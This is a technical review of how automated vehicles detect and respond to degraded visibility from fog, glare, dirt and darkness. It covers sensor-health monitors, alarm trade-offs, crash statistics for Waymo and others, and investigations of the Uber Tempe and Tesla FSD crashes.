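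The road surface is a more dependable test object because it is always present. In the hall tests, the lidar recorded about 14,000 points from the ground in dry air, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in fog with a visibility of about 8 m. If a car suddenly loses most of its ground points and detects no obstacles, it may be missing some. But puddles also deflect the pulses, so on a wet road the loss of ground points may make visibility seem worse than it is. The researchers combined such signals into a rating of good, moderate or poor for each sensor. For radar and lidar, they rated each two-metre stretch of distance separately, which is more useful for calculating a suitable speed than a single label for the weather.

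### Blocked and dazzled sensors

Dirt on a lens needs a different test because the air may be clear. The software that locates dirt in an image can work on coarse tiles or pixel by pixel, and *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) compares the two approaches. People who label the training images disagree about how badly a given smear blocks the view, so the software is trained on inconsistent labels.

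*VALISENS* (2025) trained a classifier to name camera faults from the raw image. In a separate road test, an object detector's average precision was 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken lens and 0.28 with a leaf over part of the lens. Naming the fault isn't enough to determine how much the car can still detect, because a leaf interferes more with detection when it covers the lane than when it covers the sky.

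A fully blocked lidar should be easier to notice. In *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions*, covering the lidar completely with mud removed up to 99.9% of the points from a test target. Partial covering is harder to recognise because open country also returns few points.

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, built a monitor for driver assistance cameras that covers twelve kinds of degradation, including fog, glare and a blocked lens. It estimates the severity s of each kind from 0 to 1, then multiplies the terms (1 − s)^w together to get a health score. The weight w is larger for more dangerous kinds. A single severe fault can therefore bring the score close to zero.

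Aher added twelve kinds of degradation to clear road images, increasing the severity of each in steps. The monitor raised an alarm when the health score fell below 0.8, and the object detector was counted as failing once its accuracy had dropped by a fifth. Seven kinds of degradation made the detector fail, and the alarm came before the failure in all seven. It came 0.5 earlier on the severity scale for fog and for a blocked lens, 0.3 earlier for rain and low light, and only 0.1 earlier for motion blur. Three standard measures of image quality gave no warning before the failure, and neither did the detector's own confidence.

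The alarm also went off for the five kinds of degradation that never made the detector fail, including glare. A monitor that reacts to slight degradation will nearly always warn early. The same margin in severity can also give different amounts of warning time. If fog thickens steadily from nothing to the maximum over a minute, a margin of 0.5 gives 30 seconds of warning, but a car that drives into the same fog within two seconds gets one second.

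On real photographs of fog, rain and snow, the monitor identified the weather with 84.2% accuracy, weighting each kind equally. All the photographs showed bad weather, so the test could not measure how often the monitor would raise an alarm on a clear day. Aher also lists faults that the monitor was not trained to recognize, such as dead pixels and a wiper crossing the view.

### Disagreeing sensors and unfamiliar data

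Disagreement between sensors can also indicate that one of them is wrong. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) calculates the vehicle's movement from lidar and motion sensors, calculates it again from radar and motion sensors, and compares the results. Comparing two sensors cannot reveal an obstacle that both miss, as a camera and a lidar may in dense fog.

The same system recognises unfamiliar data using a network that its designers trained to compress and reconstruct short sequences of measurements from a properly working lidar. The network reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error indicates a problem, and nobody has to collect examples of every fault. When the lidar seems unreliable, the system switches to radar to work out where the vehicle is. This switch does not solve the separate task of finding obstacles.

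Unfamiliar data is an imperfect sign of danger. A detector can work well in a town it has never seen. Once engineers have trained a system on plenty of foggy images, such images no longer count as unfamiliar, although the detection range is as short as before. In Aher's comparison, a monitor that measured only how far an image differed from clear ones warned before the detector failed, but its margin was 0.19, compared with 0.47 for the monitor trained on specific degradations.

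### Why confidence can stay high

A detector's confidence score for a box reflects how strongly the image matches patterns from training, and a detector trained on clear images has not learned to lower its score in poor light. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows a night scene in which a detector labels a train as a bus with a confidence of 0.999. That error is fairly harmless because a car would brake for either. A missed vehicle is worse because it has no box and therefore no score.

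A detector is well calibrated if, among the boxes it draws with a confidence of 0.7, about 70% are correct. To measure calibration error, researchers group boxes by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and the share that is correct, giving more weight to larger groups. If a detector draws 100 boxes at 0.9 and 70 are correct, the calibration error is 0.2. Good calibration helps a planner that weighs the probability of an obstacle against the harm of stopping, because the probability then matches how often an obstacle is really there.

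In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera-based detectors on clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. DETR's calibration error rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, and Faster R-CNN's rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in rain. Three versions of the YOLO detector stayed below 0.03 in all conditions.

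The newest version of YOLO found 55% of the people in the clear images and 36% of those in the night images, while the share of its person boxes that were correct barely changed, from 75% to 74%. Its confidence was about right for the boxes it drew, but it drew no box, and therefore gave no confidence score, for nearly two thirds of the people at night. The night images come from a different collection, so darkness may not explain the whole drop.

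Engineers often repair calibration with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. With a constant of 2, a yes-or-no confidence of 0.999 becomes about 0.97. Scaling cannot add a box for an obstacle the network missed. Engineers also usually choose the constant on clean data, so it may not suit bad weather. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of satellite-image models, scaling barely changed one group's average calibration error under cloud, from 0.400 to 0.403. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) explains a similar failure: scaling changes the probabilities but cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the scores don't already do so.

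Another approach compares several predictions for the same scene and treats a wide spread as uncertainty. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a wide spread when a partly hidden stop sign was detected late, even in clear weather. But if fog completely hides an object in the image, the predictions may all agree that nothing is there.

Li and colleagues test in advance which weather a given detector can handle, rather than relying on its live confidence. They added controlled amounts of fog, rain and darkness to real road images. In the darkest setting, with fog equivalent to an optical range of about 100 m, only one of three detectors fell below the required standard, and it was the one that scored best on clear images. When they used one detector's limits to predict whether another would pass, they were wrong in 34.5% of cases, compared with about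 1% when they used the detector's own limits. A company would therefore have to repeat the tests whenever it replaced its detector, and the car would still have to measure the current weather to know which result applied.

### A monitor for missed obstacles

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained a monitor to predict a lidar detector's misses directly. The monitor uses the detector's internal signals from four successive frames, half a second apart, to estimate whether the detector has missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide. The detector had missed something in 918 (15%) of the 6,019 test frames, which came from ordinary driving recordings.

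The table gives the false alarms at four settings of the monitor. The last column follows from the other two and the share of frames with a miss, which is 15%.

| Frames with a miss that raise an alarm | Frames without a miss that raise an alarm | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

At the most sensitive setting, the probability of a missed object is 18% after an alarm, up from 15%, which is too small an increase to justify stopping a car. The detector's highest confidence score predicted misses less accurately than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain both more confident detections and more objects to miss.

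A version of the monitor that predicted misses half a second ahead did about as well as one that judged the current frame, and at 2.5 seconds it did only slightly worse. Part of this performance may come from misses that had already begun and continued. The results don't separate fog, rain and darkness, so they don't show whether the monitor works better or worse when the weather causes the misses.

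### Where to set the alarm

In this invented example, a fleet of driverless cars makes 10,000 trips, and fog makes the normal speed unsafe on 100 of them. The company can set its monitor to be sensitive or insensitive.

| | Sensitive | Insensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Foggy trips on which the car stops | 95 | 70 |
| Foggy trips on which it drives on blind | 5 | 30 |
| Needless stops on the 9,900 other trips | 990 | 50 |

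The sensitive setting prevents 25 blind trips but causes 940 extra stops, so it is the better choice if a blind trip does more than about 38 times as much harm as a needless stop. In a week with fog on 1,000 of the 10,000 trips, and with the same error rates, that threshold is about 3.4 times. A fleet should therefore make its monitors more sensitive when fog is likely, and a shared fog map would be useful for this.

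Frequent checks make false alarms a bigger problem. A monitor that runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks will raise 3.6 an hour. Requiring an alarm to persist for a second would remove many of them, but it would also delay every real warning by a second.

*Evidence of Absence* measured the trade-off between early detection and false alarms for a system that uses sound to detect approaching vehicles hidden from view. The most sensitive version detected every vehicle, on average 2.29 seconds before it came into sight, with 350 false alarms per hour. A stricter version detected 88% of them 1.69 seconds ahead, with 107 false alarms per hour. The recordings without a hazard lasted only about six minutes, so the second rate is based on roughly eleven alarms and could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 214 per hour.

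Object detectors face the same trade-off with their confidence thresholds. Taylor and colleagues chose a threshold on clear days, aiming to miss no more than 20% of objects, but at night the detectors missed 28% to 36%. Lowering the threshold enough to meet the target at night produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. Tracking would remove the false alarms that vanish in the next frame, but a car could hardly brake for all the others.

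They propose first deciding how many times worse it is to miss an object than to raise a false alarm. If this ratio is λ, dropping a box that is real with probability p has an expected loss of λp, and keeping it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The detector should then keep every box with p of at least 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 99, it keeps any box with at least a 1% chance of being real. The rule is only as good as the estimate of p, and it cannot recover an object for which the detector proposed no box.

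For a real car, the useful measure is how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and respond. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA asks for the time between an obscurity coming into view and the system recognising it, and the time between recognition and an alert. In a driverless car, the second interval would end when the car begins to slow. NHTSA has reason to ask, since its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance system missed the poor visibility or warned only just before impact.

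### From a warning to a lower speed

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, connected a visibility estimate to a car's controls in simulation. Every two seconds, a model that interprets images labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting. The software converts the labels into a value for tyre grip and a visibility score o between 0 and 1. It then adds a margin to the following distance required by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety,

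(d₀ + kv)·(1 − o)^α

where v is the speed, and d₀, k and α are constants that set the size of the margin. Lower grip also reduces the braking and steering that the controller may use.

In 54 simulated runs, a vehicle ahead braked hard to a stop. The adaptive controller succeeded in all of them, while the same controller with fixed good-weather settings succeeded in 81.5%. Most of the fixed controller's failures happened because it braked and steered too hard for the grip available on snow and left its lane. None of these runs involved fog, but the adaptive controller also completed separate runs in fog behind a vehicle travelling at constant speed.

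The labels may come too late for a sudden fog bank. The image model needs about 1.2 seconds for each image, so a bank that begins just after one image can go unrecognised for 3.2 seconds. At 78 km/h, the car covers 69 m in that time. A more basic problem is that the controller treats the road as clear whenever the car detects no vehicle ahead. It then switches off its distance rule and aims for its normal cruising speed, whatever the visibility score.

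*Quantile-Physics Hybrid Framework for Safe-Speed Recommendation under Diverse Weather Conditions* (2026) closes that gap by capping the recommended speed so that a vehicle can stop within the visible distance, whether or not anything is ahead. Its visibility data come from roadside weather stations in ten-minute records, which are too infrequent to track drifting fog. A driverless car could instead base the cap on a live estimate of its own detection range, such as Lee's.

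Aher proposes a graded response: a longer following distance when the health score drops below 0.9, and a handover to the driver or a minimal risk manoeuvre below 0.6. Under the formula for the score, fog alone would trigger the manoeuvre at a severity of about 0.33. In the image tests, the detector lost a fifth of its accuracy only at a severity of around 0.7. With the proposed thresholds, a driverless car would therefore stop in fog that had reduced its detector's accuracy only slightly, though Aher says that each vehicle needs its own thresholds.

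## Crash records by light and weather

Laboratory tests can show that a detector misses people in fog, but not how often that leads to a crash on the road. Calculating that rate requires the number of crashes and the number of miles driven in each kind of light and weather. Companies in the United States must report many of their crashes to the federal government, but no national rule requires them to report their miles. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal from the crash records about driverless cars in general, but very little about how they perform in fog.

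### An early warning about dawn and dusk

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) uses data on 2,100 crashes of automated cars and 35,113 crashes of human-driven cars in California. Of the automated cars' crashes, 1,099 involved cars with an automated driving system and 1,001 involved driver assistance. The main result is based on 548 Californian crashes of cars with an automated driving system. The researchers matched each of these with five crashes of human-driven cars at or near the same place, on the same type of road, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day.

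They then calculated which features differed between the two groups of crashes. An odds ratio above 1 means a feature was more common in the automated cars' crashes, after allowing for the other features in the model. The ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79) and 0.335 for rain (95% confidence interval 0.195 to 0.577). The final model has no estimate for fog or full darkness.

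The abstract describes the first result as automated cars crashing more often than human drivers at dawn and dusk. But the analysis compares crashes with crashes, so it can't measure how often either group crashes. If both groups drive the same share of their miles at dusk, the odds ratio equals

(automated rate at dusk / human rate at dusk) ÷ (automated rate otherwise / human rate otherwise)

A ratio of 5.25 could come from a car that crashes 5.25 times as often as human drivers at dusk and equally often the rest of the time, which would make it dangerous at dusk. It could also come from a car that crashes as often as human drivers at dusk and about a fifth as often the rest of the time, which would make it at least as safe as a human driver in any light.

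Matching also causes difficulty because crashes at the same time of day mostly happen in the same light, and a matched group adds nothing to the estimate unless the light differs within it. The light may differ because of the season, which is not a listed matching factor, or because a company and a police officer draw the line between dusk and night differently. Without matching, the difference is reversed, with 3.5% of the automated cars' crashes happening at dawn or dusk, against 4.9% of human drivers' crashes. The 3.5% includes crashes of cars with driver assistance and amounts to only about 74 crashes, and the matched analysis can have used only some of them.

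Crash records for automated cars include crashes in which a person was driving. This was true of 72% of the 67 crashes in which a car with an automated driving system hit a human-driven vehicle from behind. Reporting rules also differ. California requires companies that test automated cars to report damage of any amount, whereas human drivers typically report a crash to the police only when the damage exceeds $1,000.

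Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that cameras and other sensors adapt too slowly to changing light at dusk. That is plausible, since low sun can interfere with a camera, but their data can't confirm it. They credit the low figure for rain partly to radar. A simpler explanation is that companies may have kept test cars off the road in heavy rain, while people who own cars with driver assistance drive them in any weather. Among all 2,100 crashes, the share in rain was about 14 percentage points higher for driver assistance than for automated driving systems, which implies roughly 18% against 4% or 5%.

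### Later crash counts

Larger samples have not settled the question. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) describes 1,477 crashes of cars with automated driving systems, of which 914 happened in daylight, 43 (2.9%) at dawn or dusk, and 54 in rain. The dawn and dusk share is again low, which would be reassuring if the cars drove more than 2.9% of their miles at those hours, but crash counts don't show how much they drove then.

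*SAVeD* (2025) uses social media videos of crashes and near misses involving cars with driver assistance. Most of the incidents happened in clear weather and daylight, but the assisted car was more often at fault in rain, in snow and on unlit roads at night. This agrees with the track tests of automatic braking. However, people choose which videos to post, and the supervising driver may have caused some of the incidents in which the assisted car was at fault.

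Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared types of crash rather than crash rates per mile. The study covers 2,450 crashes of cars with automated driving systems and compares the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead 0.12 times for each time they were hit from behind (interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with 1 for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers.

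Late detection of a stopped car or a fallen branch would cause crashes of this kind, so their rarity is encouraging. But the figures combine all weather, and although Jang accounts for lighting in part of the analysis, the study gives no separate result for darkness. It also does not contradict the dusk result, because Jang considers the two studies' designs not directly comparable.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

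The most informative independent comparison so far is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. It compares them with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same areas. It excludes freeways because the driverless cars did not use them.

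Companies report many minor crashes that a private driver would never report to the police, so Teoh and colleagues read the crash descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The table gives the rate ratios, where 1 means the same rate as human drivers.

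| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |

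The overall advantage is far too large to be chance. The injury figure is harder to interpret because 31 of the 64 cars had no occupants to injure. The reduction was smaller in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%). Human drivers in San Francisco had about half as many reported crashes per mile as those in Phoenix, which leaves less room for improvement, so fog may not explain the difference.

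Teoh and colleagues recorded light and road surface for 64 Waymo crashes. Of these, 26 (41%) happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human crashes, and two happened on wet roads. The researchers warn that these shares don't measure risk, because miles driven are not available by light or weather for either Waymo or human drivers. The study counts dawn and dusk as light, so its data can't be used to check the earlier result about them. It also gives no figure for fog.

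A rough calculation for darkness assumes that Waymo and human drivers drove the same share of their miles in the dark. Waymo's crash rate would then be 0.32 × 41/27, or about 0.49, times the human rate in the dark and about 0.27 times in the light. Robotaxis probably work more at night than private cars do, and if Waymo's share of dark miles were twice the human share, the ratio in the dark would fall to about 0.24. Waymo would do worse than human drivers in the dark only if its share of dark miles were less than half of theirs, which seems unlikely for a taxi service. Darkness in cities therefore does not seem to cancel Waymo's advantage, though most of those streets have lamps and lidar works at night.

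Waymo's own figures cover more distance, over 220 million driverless miles to the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). The company reports 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer causing any injury. These percentages combine all light and weather. Waymo publishes its mileage by location (Waymo, 2025), and has said that a meaningful comparison between automated systems must account for weather and hours of operation, among other factors (Waymo, 2023).

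A driverless car can have an excellent overall crash record and still perform badly in fog, because it drives so few of its miles there. If 1% of a fleet's miles are foggy and its crash rate in fog is ten times its rate elsewhere, its overall rate is only 9% higher than it would be without the fog. A 68% reduction in crashes compared with human drivers would shrink to about 65%.

### What American crash reports record

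Most of these studies use crash reports that NHTSA has required from named companies since 2021 under its Standing General Order. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The table shows the rules in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance system |
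|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | Not on this ground alone |
| Other damage above $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

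Both of the failures that poor visibility causes can go unreported under these rules. If a driverless car stops in foggy traffic and another vehicle lightly hits it from behind, the company need not report the crash. Companies need not report near misses either, and NHTSA has refused to add them because of the extra work for companies. However, a driverless car that stops badly counts as involved in a crash between two other vehicles if someone alleges that it contributed.

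NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the published data, lists the reporting form's options for light as daylight, dawn or dusk, and darkness with or without street lamps. For weather, companies can tick several boxes, including rain, snow and "fog/smoke". The "fog/smoke" box covers everything from thin haze to fog thick enough to cut a lidar's range to 20 m. There is no box for glare or dust, so a crash caused by a low sun may be recorded as "daylight" and "clear", just like a crash in perfect visibility. NHTSA has since shortened the form, so newer reports may contain less detail.

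It is hard for an outsider to fill these gaps from other sources. NHTSA publishes the time of day, month and year of a crash, but not the day, and it may withhold the exact location. An outsider can therefore estimate how high the sun stood over the city, but can't look up whether there was fog without knowing the day.

Companies may also claim three items as confidential: the version of the system, the written description of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. The last would show whether the company meant the car to drive in such weather. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the descriptions, and some were blacked out completely. Lighting is hard to infer even from the readable text. Jang used a language model to work it out from the descriptions, and the model's answers matched the companies' own entries in 86% of the cases that could be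 checked. With an error rate of 14%, misclassified crashes could outnumber correctly classified ones in a category as small as dawn and dusk.

Companies report only the driver-assistance crashes they hear about. A manufacturer whose cars send crash data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that waits for complaints, so its record can look worse.

The most important omission from the crash reports is mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that without it, crash counts reflect the size of a system's fleet and the conditions it drives in as well as how the system behaves. Commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage, but the agency declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), explaining that the reporting order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to allow "apples-to-apples"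 comparison. It can demand mileage in a follow-up investigation, such as its current one into nine crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance system in poor visibility. This is a reasonable use of the agency's time, but without routine mileage reports, nobody outside the companies can calculate a crash rate in fog.

### How few foggy miles there are

Mileage by weather would be of limited help, because fog is rare. At the British test site described earlier, visibility was below 1,000 m about 1% of the time. If the same share applied to the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, the cars would have driven about 500,000 miles in fog. The true figure could be much lower, because Phoenix is in a desert.

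At the average human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, a fleet would have about two crashes in 500,000 miles. If crashes happen independently, a fleet with that rate would have none over that distance 13% of the time. Driving 500,000 miles in fog without a crash would therefore be weak evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers.

Three crashes would also be too few to show whether the fleet is safer than human drivers. The measured rate would be 6 per million miles, but the 95% interval would run from 1.2 to 17.5, or from a third of the average human driver's rate to four times it. The real data in the table's pedestrian row have the same problem, since one crash is compatible with a rate anywhere from 97% below that of human drivers to 69% above it.

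If the same 1% of Waymo's 220 million miles were in fog, that would be 2.2 million miles, and the average human rate would produce about nine crashes over that distance. If Waymo had only three, the interval for its crash rate would run from 0.3 to 4.0 per million miles, with the upper end just below the human average. Waymo may therefore already have enough data for a rough answer about fog in general, but a fair comparison would also need the human crash rate in fog, which is probably above average.

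Most of that fog is too thin to matter much, however. If a tenth of the foggy miles had an optical range below about 100 m, where serious losses begin, Waymo would have driven 220,000 such miles. At the average human rate, that distance would produce 0.9 crashes. Crashes that injure a pedestrian are too few to compare by weather. Waymo has reported on its safety page 93% fewer of them than the human benchmark, or 87 fewer, which implies only six or seven in all weather.

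### Miles that never enter the record

When a company pauses its service in bad weather, its crash statistics don't include driving in the hardest conditions. Waymo, for example, suspended service in Atlanta because of floods, according to a report linked in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

A company can lower its crash rate by not driving in dense fog, even if its cars detect obstacles no better than before. For example, a hypothetical fleet drives 10 million miles a year. It has 1 crash per million miles on 9.9 million clear miles, 4 per million on 50,000 miles of thin fog, and 36 per million on 50,000 miles of dense fog. That makes 11.9 crashes, or 1.19 per million miles. If the company stops driving in dense fog, the fleet has 10.1 crashes on 9.95 million miles, or 1.02 per million, which is 15% lower.

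Pausing service in fog still improves safety, at least if the passengers stay at home or take a train, and it is fair to credit the company for this when judging the whole service. But the lower crash rate is then evidence about the company's judgement of the weather as well as about its sensors. The human average still includes everyone who drove through the same fog, so a comparison of driving ability would have to exclude those hours for both the cars and human drivers.

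A pause in service also doesn't keep every car out of fog, because some are already on the road when it arrives. These cars are most likely to detect an obstacle late or stop in a live lane during their last few miles, which make up a tiny part of any fleet's total. The 50 million miles in the independent study include no freeway driving, and freeways are where stopping in a live lane is most dangerous.

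## Investigations of collisions after late or mistaken detection

Crash records may include the light and the weather, but rarely the reason the car failed to stop. Investigators with the car's own data can often work out the reason, and time events to within a fraction of a second. The three cases below concern a test car with a safety driver, a driver assistance system and a driverless car. Only the second clearly involves poor visibility. In the other two, the sensors had detected the pedestrian long before the car hit her.

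### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's developmental automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crossing, and the car was approaching at about 44 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software classified her and the path it predicted for her. The table adds the car's distance from the point of impact, partly calculated from the recorded speeds.

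| Seconds before impact | Distance | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 99 m | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
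| 1.5 | 28 m | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The radar detected her first, and the lidar supplied the later classifications. The sensors detected her early enough, but the software handled the detections badly. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. It therefore usually treated a newly classified object as stationary. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. As a result, it did not predict that she would be in front of the car until she was almost there.

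The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. Its designers had not programmed it to assume that pedestrians away from a marked crossing intended to cross. It could still predict this from a person's movement, but only if its classification of that person stayed the same.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a build-up of braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the safety driver a chance to act. It did not alert the driver when that second began. Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms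 would cause violent, needless manoeuvres.

After that one second, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Without the delay, if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at about 33 mph, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. The car's own limits let braking build up at only 5 m/s³, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Uber later removed the delay and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. By the same calculation, these changes would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph.

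The wrong predictions mattered more than the limits on braking. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, the car was about 50 m away and needed about 42 m to stop within its original braking limits. A correct prediction at that moment would have prevented the collision without any change to the brakes.

### How much the darkness mattered

Radar and lidar do not need daylight, and the system reported no sensor failure. Four nights later, police drove the same car towards an officer in dark clothes who was holding a bicycle at the crash site. The driver saw her from 637 feet (194 m). The driver was going at 5 mph and knew what to look for, which made the test easy, but 194 m is more than four times the distance the car needed to stop. NTSB investigators who were present judged that the street lamps lit her path well enough for a driver to see her.

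The car's cameras recorded a darker scene. Both the driving system's forward camera and the camera that monitored the fleet show the pedestrian only about two seconds before impact, shoes first. Darkness may therefore have deprived the software of its most detailed information for telling a person from a bicycle or a car. That could have contributed to the changing classifications, although the NTSB does not list darkness as a cause. Still, a car has to stop for any of the three in its path, so doubt about which it had detected should not have mattered so much.

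Two simulations also suggest that the software contributed to the crash. In one, Uber reran the crash with a September 2018 version of its software, which recognised a pedestrian at 88 m and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber's engineers already knew about the crash, so the result is weak evidence of how the new version would handle a different unexpected situation.

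Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking because the two companies' systems used the same radar frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the collision with its system on, varying how the woman walked. In 17 of 20 simulations the car avoided her, usually because it slowed enough for her to get clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

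Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it cannot show how much the darkness mattered. A track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research is better evidence. Thatcham recreated the conditions of the crash with a standard Volvo and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

### The safety driver's part

The NTSB gave the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond.

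The NTSB lists as contributing causes Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak supervision of its drivers, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The software relied on the driver to handle emergencies, and she now had to monitor it alone. People are bad at this kind of monitoring, and the NTSB cites research showing that they get worse as the automation fails less often. The driver had completed the same test route 73 times in automated mode.

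The software faults are the part of the Uber case most relevant to driverless cars. The probable cause, the driver's distraction, is the least relevant because a driverless car has no driver. Removing the driver from Uber's design would also have removed its main protection against the software faults.

### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry (PE24031) into four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million cars. NHTSA wanted to know whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond properly, whether there had been other such crashes, and what Tesla had changed.

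One of the four crashes, near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, was fatal. Police date it to the 27th and NHTSA to the 28th. According to a police statement reported by CBS News, two vehicles had collided on Interstate 17 just after 5 p.m. and blocked the left lane. A Toyota stopped, and two people got out to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of those people, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. Police did not charge the Tesla's driver because the sun had been in the driver's eyes.

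Carscoops reports that the Tesla's own video shows direct sunlight obscuring the road ahead. According to Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash*, glare had also impaired drivers' vision in the earlier collision. This makes the driver's failure easier to understand, but it is a poor defence of the system, because when glare blinds the driver and the cameras at the same moment, nobody can correct the system's mistake. The only safe response is to have slowed down already. Tesla has settled the family's lawsuit on undisclosed terms.

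A supervising driver can take over in time only if the car detects that its cameras are impaired and warns the driver early enough. Tesla introduced its degradation detection system for this purpose when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry, finding that in the crashes it reviewed, the system had failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or had warned the driver only immediately before the crash.

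Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which warnings came late or not at all. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not say whether those vehicles were moving, which would affect how much radar could have helped.

Drivers need earlier warnings at higher speeds. A driver at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 114 m to stop, so the warning must come nearly four seconds before the car would otherwise reach the obstacle. Even then, the driver must either see the obstacle or be willing to brake without seeing it.

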